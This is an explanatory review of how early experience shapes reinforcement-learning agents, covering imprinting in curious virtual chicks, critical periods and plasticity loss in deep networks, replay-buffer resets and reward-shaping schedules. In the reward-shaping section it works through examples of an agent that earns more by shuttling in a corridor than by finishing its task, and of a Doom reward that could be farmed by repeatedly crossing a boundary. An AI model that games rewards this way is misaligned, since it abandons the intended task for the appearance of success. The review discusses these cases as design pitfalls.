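An agent can end up preferring what it knows even though it was trained to seek surprises. Lee et al. and McGraw et al. give the same explanation. The agent learns to approach its companions because they are the least predictable things in an otherwise still and empty world, and it keeps approaching them after learning stops.

Suppose a blue companion fish gives a surprise of 0.5 per step at first and the wall gives 0.1. By the end of training, the forward model has improved and these figures have fallen to 0.2 and 0. Approaching the companion still earns more reward, so the policy still does it. The researchers then freeze the weights and introduce an orange fish that would give a surprise of 0.6. The policy has no access to that number. It only maps images to actions, and it has learned to approach when the image contains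 a blue fish. The agent therefore swims to the blue fish, even though the orange one would earn more of the surprise reward it was trained on if the curiosity module were still giving rewards.

On this account, curiosity stops when the weights freeze. The behavior of the agents that Lee and colleagues raised without companions fits this account well. In the test, they kept ignoring other agents, even though these were entirely new to them and should have fascinated a curious agent.

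By the same reasoning, an agent that kept learning would lose interest in its companions and leave them. McGraw and colleagues say that curiosity "must be subject to a learning window" to produce social grouping. Neither they nor Lee and colleagues tested this by leaving learning on, or by freezing some agents earlier than others. The effect of timing is therefore still an assumption, and the rest of the explanation depends on it.

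There are other ways to get the same behaviour, and fairly simple tests could separate them:

| Possible cause | What a test should find |
|---|---|
| The familiar object was still surprising when learning stopped | In the last episodes, intrinsic reward is higher near the object than elsewhere |
| Approach is a habit left over from early training | The surprise has faded by then, and further training weakens the preference |
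| The network doesn't respond to the novel object | The agent ignores the novel object even when the alternative is a blank wall |
| The agent approaches anything conspicuous | The agent approaches a novel object as readily as the familiar one when each is paired with a blank wall |

The results for the three algorithms weakly favour lasting surprise. If the forward model receives one picture at a time, it can't determine which way a rocking object is turning, so some of its error never goes away. Random Network Distillation depends only on the current picture, and its reward shrinks once the agent has seen the object from every available angle. Contrastive Curiosity rewards a change of view, which an agent can get by looking back and forth between the object and the wall. This would put the three in the order that Pak and colleagues found, 67%, 59% and 50%. But this explanation is after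 the fact, and the algorithms also differ in other ways.

Real chicks fit this account less well. They switch from preferring novelty to preferring the familiar within about an hour, but their sensitive period lasts for days, so they are still learning when the switch happens. Lemaire and colleagues gave chicks one object for a day and a second object for the next two days, and the chicks then spent 63% of their time with the second. Bateson's model explains this with two attractions, one to the familiar and one to slight novelty, which grow at different rates. The artificial agents have only the attraction to novelty, and they come to prefer the familiar because their weights are frozen.

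### When curiosity did not favour company

*Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, shows how much agents' preferences depend on what else is in their world. The experiment placed two agents on a ring where they could only move left, move right or stay still. An agent receives the same buzz when it crosses the other agent, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that follows the other agent at a constant distance. When the two agents cross, both receive the buzz, but an agent receives nothing when the other crosses its shadow. People who play this game spend most of their time with each other.

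The agents had no pictures to predict. A separate network predicted whether the next step would bring a buzz and gave a confidence $p$ in its answer. The agent then received the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - p & \text{if the prediction was right} \\ p^n & \text{if it was wrong} \end{cases}$$

When $n = 2$ and the predictor's confidence is 0.5, a correct prediction earns the agent 0.5 and an error earns 0.25, so the agent does better where the predictions come true. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct prediction earns 0.1 and an error earns 0.81, so the agent does better by finding situations where the predictor is highly confident but wrong.

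With this reward alone, the agents showed no overall preference for each other. They would cross either the other agent or the fixed object, move away, and come back to cross it again. Fernando and colleagues explain that any predictor has limits, so a policy can always find surprises at the edge of what the predictor has learned, even without a partner.

Other rewards did bring the agents together, including two that a fixed object can't provide. The first was for copying the pattern of buzzes an agent had just felt and for having its own pattern copied. The second was for influencing the other agent and being influenced in turn. Fernando and colleagues measured this influence by how much information the buzzes an agent caused carried about the buzzes it then received, and the reverse.

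This contradicts the fish study less directly than it seems to. The fish had no other moving thing to be curious about, while the ring offered two alternatives to company. The fish could also recognise a companion by sight, but an agent on the ring could identify its partner only by how it reacted. Fernando and colleagues also counted crossings during training, so their figures describe what the reward was encouraging at the time rather than what a frozen agent would choose.

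The agents also strongly preferred each other for a brief period around iteration 200 of more than 2,000. If Fernando and colleagues had frozen the weights then, as the Indiana group does at the end of rearing, the agents might well have looked sociable permanently. Nobody has run that experiment, but it would directly test whether an agent's preference depends on when its weights are frozen.

### What chicks bring with them

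The virtual animals start with random weights, and McGraw and colleagues take the animals' success as proof that social grouping can emerge from general learning mechanisms, without inborn machinery for social life. This is a claim about what is possible, but real chicks do have unlearned preferences, such as for red and blue over green and yellow, and for things that move as animals do.

These preferences affect whether the same amount of early exposure produces a lasting attachment. In another experiment by Lemaire and colleagues, chicks spent one day with a blue or a green object and two days with a pink one, then chose between blue and green. All 17 chicks that had started with blue still preferred it. Of the 16 that had started with green, only 2 preferred green, and 8 preferred the blue object they had never seen before. *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals*, Queen Mary University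 of London's announcement of a 2026 model by Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort, proposes that young animals combine several weak inborn biases, which helps them avoid false alarms before they have any experience.

Some expectations also seem to precede experience and persist despite evidence against them. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, studied whether chicks expect a hidden object to keep existing. They relied on imprinting, because a chick will search for an object it has imprinted on. Eight chicks grew up with an object that never passed behind anything. When it first disappeared behind one of two screens, all eight spent more time by that screen than by the other.

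Another eight chicks grew up watching the object go behind screens thousands of times. For four of them, it always came back from behind the same screen, while for the other four it always came back from behind the opposite one, as if it had teleported. Both patterns were equally predictable, so a learner without prior assumptions should have learned either one. All eight chicks searched behind the screen where the object had vanished, including the four that had only seen it reappear from behind the other one.

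Wood and colleagues conclude that the expectation forms before hatching and constrains what the chick can learn afterwards. They suggest that waves of spontaneous activity in the unborn chick's retina provide the training data, since these waves hold together and move along continuous paths much as objects do. A critical period may then fix the expectation. A simpler explanation of the second experiment is that chicks go to where they last saw the object. This explains the first experiment less well, because a screen sometimes moved over the object and carried it to one side, and seven of the eight chicks still searched behind the correct screen.

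This expectation withstands only some kinds of contrary experience, since chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence. It is also a belief about where things are, not a preference, but it bears on preferences because it suggests that an animal's training begins before birth or hatching. Wood and colleagues propose giving artificial agents a "prenatal" stage too, in which a network trains on internally generated patterns and partly loses its plasticity before it sees the world.

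Justin Wood similarly suggested on the podcast Brain Inspired that learning something early, then shutting that learning down, could give the next stage a foundation. Samantha Wood (2026), in *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, places more of the inborn structure in the body. In her account, perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when a flexible, general-purpose network is coupled to a body already well suited to its surroundings.

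## Why early training can count for more than later training

Biologists usually attribute critical periods to biochemical changes that make an aging brain harder to rewire. Artificial networks don't undergo these changes, and all their weights can change until training ends unless a researcher freezes them, as the Indiana group did after rearing its virtual chicks. Early experience still permanently affects some networks, partly because the first things a network learns leave less error for later data to correct, and partly because long training can make a network worse at learning.

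### The test for a critical period

To test for a critical period, a researcher degrades a network's input for a stretch of training, restores it, and then trains until the score stops improving. Repeating this with the degraded stretch at different times shows whether timing matters. The stretch must be the same length each time, because otherwise an earlier start would also mean more training on degraded input. The network has a sensitive period if early damage lasts and late damage doesn't, and that period is critical if no amount of further training repairs the early damage.

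In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks to sort photographs of 32 × 32 pixels into ten classes. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each picture to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. They first blurred the pictures from the start of training and varied when the blur ended. Every network then trained for another 160 epochs (passes through the training set) on sharp pictures, as many as a comparison network trained only on sharp pictures had in total. Networks whose blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs never caught up, and their final error rate was up to three times that of the comparison network.

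In one experiment, researchers blurred a network's training pictures for only 40 epochs and varied when the blurring began. The damage was greatest for windows around epoch 30, when an undisturbed network is improving fastest, and windows late in training did little or no harm. The effect of closing one of a kitten's eyes for 10 to 12 days depends on timing in a similar way.

Networks recovered fully from early training on upside-down pictures or shuffled class labels. Early training on random noise did have a lasting effect, but a milder one than blur, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. So lost time can't be the main cause of the damage. Achille and colleagues' explanation is that a network learns nothing from noise, but learns from blurred photographs that pictures have no fine structure. If the same holds for agents, an early stage with a misleading cue could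 do more lasting harm than one with no useful cue.

The shrinking learning rate does not fully explain the critical period, because networks trained with a constant rate also had one, though it was longer. The learning rate sets the size of each weight change. In the main experiments it shrank by 3% per epoch, so by epoch 100 it was about a twentieth of its starting value and late corrections were bound to be small.

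The research that found blur harmful to image networks and the research that found infant-like vision helpful measured different things, and neither measured what an agent values. Achille and colleagues tested accuracy on sharp pictures of the same kind as the training set, where fine texture helps. A network that relies on shape could score worse on that test and still cope better with unfamiliar pictures, so the findings may not conflict.

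### Connection strength inside the network

To see what changes when the period closes, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly a network's output depends on its weights. If changing a weight slightly alters the predicted probabilities a lot, the connection matters. If it alters them hardly at all, one could delete the connection. The *Fisher information* puts a number on this, and its total over all the weights is

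$$\text{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y|x)} \lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x) \rVert^2$$

To compute this, one takes a picture $x$, draws a class $y$ from the network's own predicted probabilities, measures how steeply the logarithm of the probability of $y$ changes with the weights, squares the result, and averages over many draws.

This total rose sharply in the early epochs and then fell, even though the network was still learning and its accuracy kept rising slowly. The network's sensitivity to blur followed nearly the same curve. A network trained on sharp pictures relied mostly on its middle layers, while one that saw blurred pictures until epoch 100 relied on its top layers, even after the pictures became sharp. When the blur ended earlier, the network went back to relying partly on its middle layers.

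This is a correlation, and the total Fisher information may fall just because the network grows more confident, even if its weights are as free to change as before. For a classifier with a single weight, an input of 1 and two classes, the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one class. That is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. The shift between layers is harder to explain this way, because it concerns each layer's share of the total.

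### The same effect in a much simpler network

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found critical periods in networks whose learning is simple enough to describe with equations. The layers of a linear network only multiply and add, so a stack of them can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't. But the stack learns differently, because the correction to each weight depends on the weights in the other layers.

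Their network has two pathways, A and B, whose outputs add up. For each feature of the task, the two contributions $K_A$ and $K_B$ must sum to a target $S$. If each pathway is a chain of $D$ layers and all the weights in a chain are equal, the learning equation for A comes down to

$$\frac{dK_A}{dt} = D\,K_A^{\,2-2/D}\,(S - K_A - K_B)$$

and B has the same equation with $K_B$ in front. The bracket is the remaining error, which the pathways share. Whatever A explains, B no longer has any reason to learn.

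The factor in front of the bracket depends on the network's depth. With one layer, the exponent is 0, so the factor is 1 and both pathways grow at the same speed whatever their size. With two layers, the exponent is 1, so a pathway that contributes a hundred times as much grows a hundred times as fast. More layers make this advantage larger.

The blocking example from the discussion of early senses fits these equations. Let A carry shape and B carry colour, and let the return for a red cross be 1. Suppose the grey stage ends early, when shape has reached only 0.1 and colour is still at its starting value of 0.001. Solving the equations from there gives:

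| Layers in each pathway | Final value from shape | Final value from colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

A grey stage must last until shape predicts the whole return to prevent a single-layer critic from learning to use colour later, but a short period of learning shape first is enough in a deep critic.

Kleinman and colleagues checked the equations against a four-layer network with a constant learning rate. They blocked learning in pathway B for 150 epochs, beginning at epoch 0, 400 or 750. After the earliest block, pathway A had learned every feature. The block at epoch 400 affected only the weaker features, which the network hadn't learned yet, and the one at epoch 750 changed nothing. Each feature therefore had its own critical period, which ended once the network had learned it.

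Pathway B could still learn. When the researchers permanently disabled one feature in pathway A, pathway B, the blocked one, later learned only that feature. Similarly, in animals with one eye closed and a small injury to the retina of the other, the deprived eye takes over only the injured region. Nothing in the equations depends on age. Pathway B stops learning because no error is left to drive it.

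A real late deficit would do more harm than the late blocks did. During a block, pathway B's weights were frozen but its output still counted towards the total, so no new error arose. An agent that suddenly lost colour would also lose colour's contribution to the value estimate. In the two-layer example, a long grey stage late in training would raise shape from 0.5 to 1. After colour returned, shape would settle at about 0.67 and colour at about 0.33, a much smaller shift than the one from a brief grey stage at the start.

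The two-pathway network always ended up computing the same overall function, whichever pathway it relied on. To find out when early training changes a network's answers, Kleinman and colleagues trained linear networks to fill in a 100 × 100 table of numbers from 2,000 known entries. A few hidden patterns generated each table, so a network that found them could work out the missing entries. The networks trained first on a table with ten patterns and then, for 30,000 epochs, on one with five. The longer a two- or three-layer network had trained on the first table, the worse it did on the missing entries of the second. Moving from a simpler table to a more complex one did no harm, and the harm from the original order disappeared when the networks had 3,000 or 4,000 known entries.

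In that last result, early training had a lasting effect only where the later data allowed more than one answer. The same ambiguity arises when an agent's goal is always a red cross, because color and shape predict the reward equally well. If the result carries over to such agents, early training should affect their preferences more than their task scores.

### When one sense crowds out another

Ordinary nonlinear networks show the same competition between inputs. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) describes a network that processed the left and right halves of each photograph in separate early layers and combined them later. The network trained first with the right half blurred, then for 180 epochs with both halves sharp.

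To see which half each unit in the last layer depended on, they held one half fixed, swapped in many versions of the other, and recorded how much the unit's activity varied. From the two variances they computed

$$\text{RSV} = \frac{\text{SV}_{\text{left}} - \text{SV}_{\text{right}}}{\text{SV}_{\text{left}} + \text{SV}_{\text{right}}}$$

A score of 0 means the unit depends equally on both halves, and 1 or −1 means it depends on only one. After normal training, most units scored near 0. After a long enough blur, they responded only to the left half, although the right half had been just as sharp and informative for 180 epochs.

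Accuracy fell much less than this would suggest, because the left half alone is usually enough to recognise the object. An agent could have a similar imbalance between colour and shape and still score perfectly on its task.

This can happen even with clear inputs. In another experiment, both halves of the input were sharp but came from different photographs during the early stage, and the network had to name the object in one or the other. Each unit specialised in one side and stayed that way even after the halves matched again. In a task that required comparing two video frames to detect motion, mismatched frames early in training cut the final accuracy by up to 20%. Networks first trained to fill in hidden patches of one frame using the other lost almost no accuracy.

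In these experiments, Kleinman and colleagues made both inputs equally informative, so only the early disturbance could lead the network to favor one over the other. Real inputs usually differ in how informative they are. *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an early "prime learning window" in which a network absorbs information fastest. The more informative input tends to dominate this window and hold back learning from the other, even without a deliberate deficit.

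### Early overfitting in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so a bad start can also spoil what it learns from next. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. The agents in the paper keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past moves that they train on repeatedly. They tend to reuse the oldest moves most, because those have been in the store longest.

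In their most drastic experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. The algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), normally updates the agent's networks once per move. The researchers let one group of agents collect 100 moves, updated them 100,000 times on those moves alone, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million further moves, the agents still hadn't recovered.

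Another SAC agent, with nine updates per move, also learned badly. When the researchers gave all the data it had collected to a new agent with the same settings, the new agent's score quickly approached the best possible. The failing agent had collected enough data to succeed but couldn't learn from it.

They therefore tried resetting: every so often, give some or all of the layers new random weights but keep the replay buffer.

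| Agent | Tasks | What they reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | last layer, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | simulated robots, from body readings | whole network, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | simulated robots, from images | last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

Each score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. The SAC gain is the least certain, because the 95% intervals with and without resets overlap. The benefit of resets grew with the number of updates per move, and at 32 updates, resets more than doubled SAC's score. Performance collapsed after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps, since the agent could relearn from the buffer. Performance was much worse when the buffer was emptied too.

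The robot experiment is incomplete evidence for a critical period. The overtraining always came at the very start, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same 100,000 updates on 100 moves would have done less harm halfway through. The scores also measure only how much reward the agents collected, so an agent's failure to run doesn't show that it has come to value something else.

### Why a critic is especially exposed

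In reinforcement learning, a critic is trained to predict future reward. Its target is the next reward plus its own discounted estimate of the rewards after that, so an error in the critic also distorts the target that should correct it. An image classifier is trained on fixed labels, so a photograph of a cat is still labeled "cat" however wrong the classifier is, and the label can still correct it.

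Suppose a critic with a single weight $w$ predicts $w$ for one situation and $2w$ for the next, perhaps because the second looks like a brighter version of the first. There is no reward, so both true values are 0. If $w$ starts at 1 and the discount is 0.9, the target for the first situation is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Moving the estimate halfway to the target raises $w$ to 1.4, which raises the target to 2.52, and the next correction raises $w$ to 1.96. The estimate grows by 40% each time. Training on the second situation, where the episode ends without reward, would pull $w$ back down, but only if the agent trains on it often enough, and a small, lopsided set of early moves may not include it.

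Nikishin and colleagues saw something similar in DrQ agents. In one run, the critic's estimates became far too high and stayed that way for hundreds of thousands of steps. In a task with rare rewards, another critic collapsed and learned nothing useful, although about 2% of the attempts in the buffer had reached the goal. Agents with resets learned near-optimal policies in both tasks. These runs concern value in the sense of predicted return, but the critics failed to estimate that return at all, rather than attaching it to one feature of the goal instead of another.

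An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick overestimated ones, which can make the errors worse. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting loop, in which unfamiliar actions with inflated estimates produce large errors, these cause large weight changes, and the larger weights inflate the estimates further.

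The PPO agents in the maze and imprinting studies are less exposed, because they keep no replay buffer and their critics don't choose the actions. But Klein and colleagues cite experiments in which PPO agents also lost the ability to learn as their training data kept changing.

### How networks lose plasticity

According to Klein and colleagues, researchers have largely moved on from early overfitting as the explanation for loss of plasticity and now look for measurable changes inside the network. Klein and colleagues define the loss as the old network's final error on a new task minus that of a randomly initialised network trained on the same task with the same budget. If the old network ends with an error of 0.30 and the new one with 0.10, the loss is 0.20.

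Networks that have lost plasticity tend to have several problems at once. One is that some units become inactive. In a network like the maze agents', a unit whose weighted total is negative for every input always outputs zero, and no correction passes through it to make it active again. A common test counts a unit as *dormant* if the ratio of its average activity to its layer's average is below some threshold.

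The weights also grow. As an agent improves, its critic must predict larger returns and makes larger errors, which cause larger weight changes. Large weights can leave units stuck at one extreme and make the error so sensitive to weight changes that small training steps become unreliable.

The *effective rank* of the features often falls too. This is the number of independent directions needed to account for nearly all the variation in the features, say 95%. If the strengths of four directions are 90, 8, 1 and 1, the first two account for 98%, so the effective rank is 2. The maze agents' critics compute value from 512 features. If those features all rise and fall together, the critic is in effect using only one number and can't give different values to situations that differ in other ways. A critic with a low effective rank might be unable to value a cross and a ring differently even if the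 reward depended on it.

Klein and colleagues arrange these into a chain of causes, in which changing data and large targets lead to unstable gradients, then growing weights, then silent units and collapsed rank. They stress that this is a hypothesis. Researchers have mostly found correlations, and the results of some interventions don't fit the chain well. For example, a training method that smooths out abrupt changes in error improved scores less than resets did, even though the reset networks had more abrupt changes. Normalising each layer's activity helps greatly on a simulated dog but lowers performance on a set of robot-arm tasks. Klein and colleagues would rather track the size of the weights and gradients than silent units or rank, which they suspect are downstream effects.

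Loss of plasticity and competition between features are different reasons for early training to last, and a designer would need to know which was at work. One technique in the survey, *plasticity injection*, could help separate them. The researcher freezes the network's final layers $h_{\text{old}}$ and adds two identical copies of some new ones:

$$Q = h_{\text{old}} + h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{copy}}$$

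Only $h_{\text{new}}$ can learn. At first, its frozen copy cancels its output, so an estimate of 0.7 becomes 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.2, which is still 0.7. If the agent then starts improving, lost plasticity was holding it back. Researchers have used this technique to study task scores. If an agent with an odd preference changed it after the injection, that would point to lost plasticity. If the preference stayed, a likelier explanation would be that the later data gave the agent no reason to change it.

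### Using a sensitive period on purpose

If networks learn some things best at certain times, a trainer could supply the right experience then. Park, Park and colleagues tried this in *Toddler-Guidance Learning* (2022, first presented in 2021), using agents that navigate a toddler-like virtual world. They compared several levels of help from a simulated mentor and reported that moderate guidance worked best when it came during a particular stretch of training. *On the Importance of Critical Period in Multi-stage Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites this result and similar work as evidence that critical periods in agents are linked to human guidance, and builds a multi-stage training method around it. A stretch when help does more good is called a sensitive period here. Calling it critical would require showing that agents without help at that time could never catch up. The guidance improved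 performance, but the toddler study doesn't establish whether it changed what the agents wanted.

Trainers can also create a critical period by limiting the learner. In *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025) restricted a language model's working memory early in training and then relaxed the limit exponentially, a smoother version of the timetable Elman used in 1993. The model did better on grammar tests than models with no limit or a fixed one. Those tests measure linguistic skill, so the result isn't evidence about the model's goals.

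A sensitive period is easier to end than to find. Lowering the learning rate ends it gradually for all weights at once. Freezing weights ends it abruptly, and a designer can freeze some layers while others keep learning. Klein and colleagues also describe a selective method that estimates how much the error would rise if each weight were set to zero. The weights that matter most to the error then change little, while training and added noise keep changing the rest.

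All of these protect whatever the network has learned, including its mistakes. Suppose a designer wants an agent to fetch red things, but an early grey stage has taught it to go to crosses. Lowering the learning rate once the agent reaches every red cross would make that preference harder to correct later, and the designer couldn't detect the mistake from the agent's perfect score. But if the learning rate stays high, the agent could just as easily lose a correct goal.

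Resets reopen the period, and they come in degrees. A *soft reset* mixes the old weights with new random ones:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\psi$$

When $\alpha$, the share of the old weight that is kept, is 0.8, an old weight of 0.5 and a random one of −0.1 combine to give 0.38. The network stays rigid if $\alpha$ is too high and forgets what it learned if $\alpha$ is too low. Full resets work best for agents with a replay buffer, since an agent without one may have nothing to relearn from. But the buffer doesn't guarantee a better goal. If every stored success involves a red cross, the new layers can again settle on either colour or shape, and any earlier layers that survived the reset may still favour shape. Nikishin and colleagues compared how much reward their agents collected with and without resets, but didn't test which of two objects an agent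 would choose.

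## Changing the reward during training

Resets and frozen weights change how a network responds to reward. A designer can also leave the network alone and change the reward itself partway through training. The size of such a change is a poor guide to its effect on what the agent predicts and pursues. Some changes alter nearly every value the critic should predict but leave the best behaviour the same, while others of only a few thousandths of a point per move can let an agent collect more reward by never finishing its task.

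### Sparse, dense and shaped rewards

A *sparse* reward arrives only at rare events, usually success, like the reward of 1 for leaving the three-square corridor. In a large maze, an agent that starts out moving at random may wander for a very long time before it gets any reward to learn from. A *dense* reward arrives on most moves, such as a small reward for each step towards the goal. *Reward shaping* means adding this kind of guidance to a task's original reward.

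Careless shaping can change which policy is best. Suppose the corridor's designer adds 0.5 for every step to the right. With a discount of 0.9, walking straight out from square 1 is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 1.215 = 2.165. But an agent that shuttles between squares 1 and 2 forever gets 0.5 on every second move, for a discounted total of 2.63, so the best policy is now to stay in the corridor.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way round this in 1999. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

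$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent that gains by stepping towards the goal therefore loses at least as much, after discounting, when it steps back again. Take potentials of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for squares 1, 2 and 3, and 0 for the world beyond the exit:

| Square | Potential | Extra reward for a step right | Value without shaping | Value with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
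| 2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Each new value is the old one minus the square's potential. This holds for any route to the exit, because the potentials in between cancel when one adds up the discounted extras:

$$(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The remaining term depends only on where the agent starts, so it can't favour one action over another. In square 2, stepping right was worth 0.900 and stepping left (then turning round and walking out) was worth 0.729. With shaping, these become 0.700 and 0.529, and the gap is still 0.171. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the general theorem that a policy is optimal with potential-based shaping exactly when it is optimal without it. If an episode ends, its final situation must have a potential of 0, or the last term in the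 sum doesn't cancel.

### What the switch does to an existing critic

Now suppose the agent learns the corridor without shaping, and the designer switches the shaping on afterwards. The best policy is the same, but the critic is wrong everywhere except square 1. Its estimates rise towards the exit (0.81, 0.90 and 1.00), while the correct values now fall (0.81, 0.70 and 0.60). Anyone who inferred the agent's preferences from its critic after retraining would conclude that it no longer favoured the exit, even though it still walked straight there. Retraining changes the agent's values in the sense of predicted return, but not in the sense of revealed preference.

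The theorem is about the best policy under a reward, and it doesn't prevent errors while the critic is out of date. In square 3, leaving now earns 0.60. Stepping back to square 2 earns −0.22 at once, and the old critic's estimate for square 2 adds 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, for a total of 0.59. The true total is 0.41, so the old estimate shrinks the advantage of leaving from 0.19 to 0.01. If the potential in square 2 were 0.25 instead of 0.2, stepping back would score higher than leaving under the old estimate.

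This problem should fade as the critic relearns. An agent that learns from longer stretches of actual reward also depends less on the critic's outdated estimates. A designer who knows the potential can avoid the problem by subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from the critic's output at the switch. An agent that has lost plasticity would have more difficulty adjusting, because the correction is largest where the potential is highest, usually near the goal.

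### From sparse to dense

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a switch from sparse to dense rewards in *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that agents should get rewards in this order because toddlers first wander about with little feedback and later pursue definite goals. For the dense reward's potential, they used the largest possible distance in the environment minus the agent's distance from the goal, so it rises as the agent gets closer.

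They compared this schedule with three others: always sparse, always dense, and dense then sparse. In LunarLander, the agent lands a spacecraft between two flags. In CartPole-Reacher, it moves a cart so that the tip of a balanced pole reaches a target, and in UR5-Reacher, it moves a six-jointed robot arm to a random point. In these three environments, the agent receives positions and speeds as numbers. In a fourth, built in the shooter game Doom, it receives first-person images and has to reach the correct one of two objects.

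Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, repeated the comparison and added two Minecraft mazes in which PPO agents learn from 114 × 64 pixel images. The cross maze has three possible goals, two used in training and one used only in testing. The playroom is a cluttered space with a randomly placed goal.

The table shows the performance scores. For schedules with a switch, it shows the score from the best of three switch times. LunarLander's score is a game score, so it can exceed 100.

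| Task | Sparse to dense | Always sparse | Always dense | Dense to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 168.9 | 142.5 | 139.7 | 142.4 |
| CartPole-Reacher | 14.6 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| UR5-Reacher | 94.2 | 0.0 | 64.2 | 0.0 |
| Cross maze, goal 0 | 81.9 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 64.0 |
| Cross maze, goal 1 | 77.2 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 57.3 |
| Cross maze, goal 2 | 63.6 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 57.3 |
| Playroom | 25.8 | 17.5 | 18.9 | 17.6 |

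Switching from sparse to dense rewards gave the highest score on every task, but it was tested with three switch times per task, while each fixed schedule had only one version. The robot arm scored 94.2 when the switch came after 3,000 of its 25,000 episodes, but about 65.6 when it came after 1,000 or 2,000, no better than with dense rewards throughout. In LunarLander, the middle switch time gave 63.4, the lowest score for that task, and results varied widely between runs.

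There is also no obvious rule for when to switch rewards. Park and colleagues put the best moment near a quarter of the way through training in every environment, but the settings in the 2025 appendix correspond to 12% for the arm, 17% for the cart and 40% for the lander. In a version of the Doom task with four objects and random positions, the agent never succeeded with the latest of the three switches but succeeded 78% of the time with the middle one. In a simulated warehouse where the agent fetches shelves, the earliest switch failed instead. On the two easier warehouse levels, dense rewards throughout did about as well as the best staged schedule.

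The dense-to-sparse results are also weaker evidence against that order than they seem. The robot arm was switched to the sparse reward after at most 12% of training, probably before it could reach anything, and an arm trained only on that sparse reward had learned nothing. The results don't show what happens when the dense reward is removed after an agent has mastered the task.

Park and colleagues compare their schedule with Edward Tolman's rats, which explored a maze without food and then, once food appeared, outperformed rats that had been fed there all along. The parallel is loose because the rats at first had no reward at the goal, whereas the agents could earn the goal reward from the first episode and later got hints on how to reach it. The two cases are nearly the same for the robot arm, since it hardly ever reached the goal by luck. It presumably gained a varied stock of movements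 from the sparse-reward stage. Making the agent's early moves more random helped in the four-object task, which fits this view.

In this set-up, the switch between stages is gradual for an agent with a replay buffer, even though the timetable makes it sudden. The pseudocode that Park and colleagues published stores each move with the reward it earned at the time and never updates that reward, so after the switch the agent trains on a mixture of shaped and unshaped moves. If the mixture is even, the critic's average target contains half the shaping, which is the same as shaping with a potential half as high.

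Some of the dense rewards also don't follow the formula closely. In the two-object Doom task, reaching the right object earns 10, and coming within 100 units of it earns another 5. If the agent collected that 5 on every approach, without losing it on the way out, it could accumulate reward by crossing the boundary repeatedly. In the Minecraft mazes, reaching the goal earns 1. Within five blocks of the goal, each step nearer earns only 0.001, and the environment takes it back if the agent moves away.

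None of these tests measured free choice. The Doom agent chooses between two objects, but it is told at the start of the episode which one earns the reward, so its success rate shows how well it follows an instruction.

### The shape of the loss surface

Both papers also examine the *policy loss*, the quantity that training the policy reduces, to try to explain why the order matters. Park and colleagues started from the current weights, moved away from them in two chosen directions, and plotted the loss over this grid as a surface. They then measured the depth of the dips in the surface, because training can get stuck in a deep one.

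In LunarLander, the average dip depth fell from 0.031 shortly after the switch from sparse to dense rewards to 0.021 after 1,600 updates. With dense rewards throughout, it fell from 0.039 to 0.035. The robot arm results were much less consistent. Its sparse-to-dense surface had the deepest dips of any schedule at four of the five measurements, up to 0.100, and the shallowest only at the last, at 0.033.

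At the end of training they measured *sharpness*, the largest rise in loss that a small change of the weights can cause:

$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le 0.02} L(\theta + \epsilon) - L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trained weights and $\epsilon$ for the change. Many researchers think that flat solutions, meaning those with low sharpness, cope better with new situations. The best sparse-to-dense agents had lower sharpness than the always-dense ones in all three tasks, though in LunarLander the difference was small relative to the spread (7.5 versus 8.7, with spreads of 3.4 and 4.4). But in the robot arm task, the always-sparse agent had the lowest sharpness, 0.09, and it never succeeded. Park and colleagues attribute this to stalled training, so low sharpness alone evidently does not show that an agent has found a robust solution.

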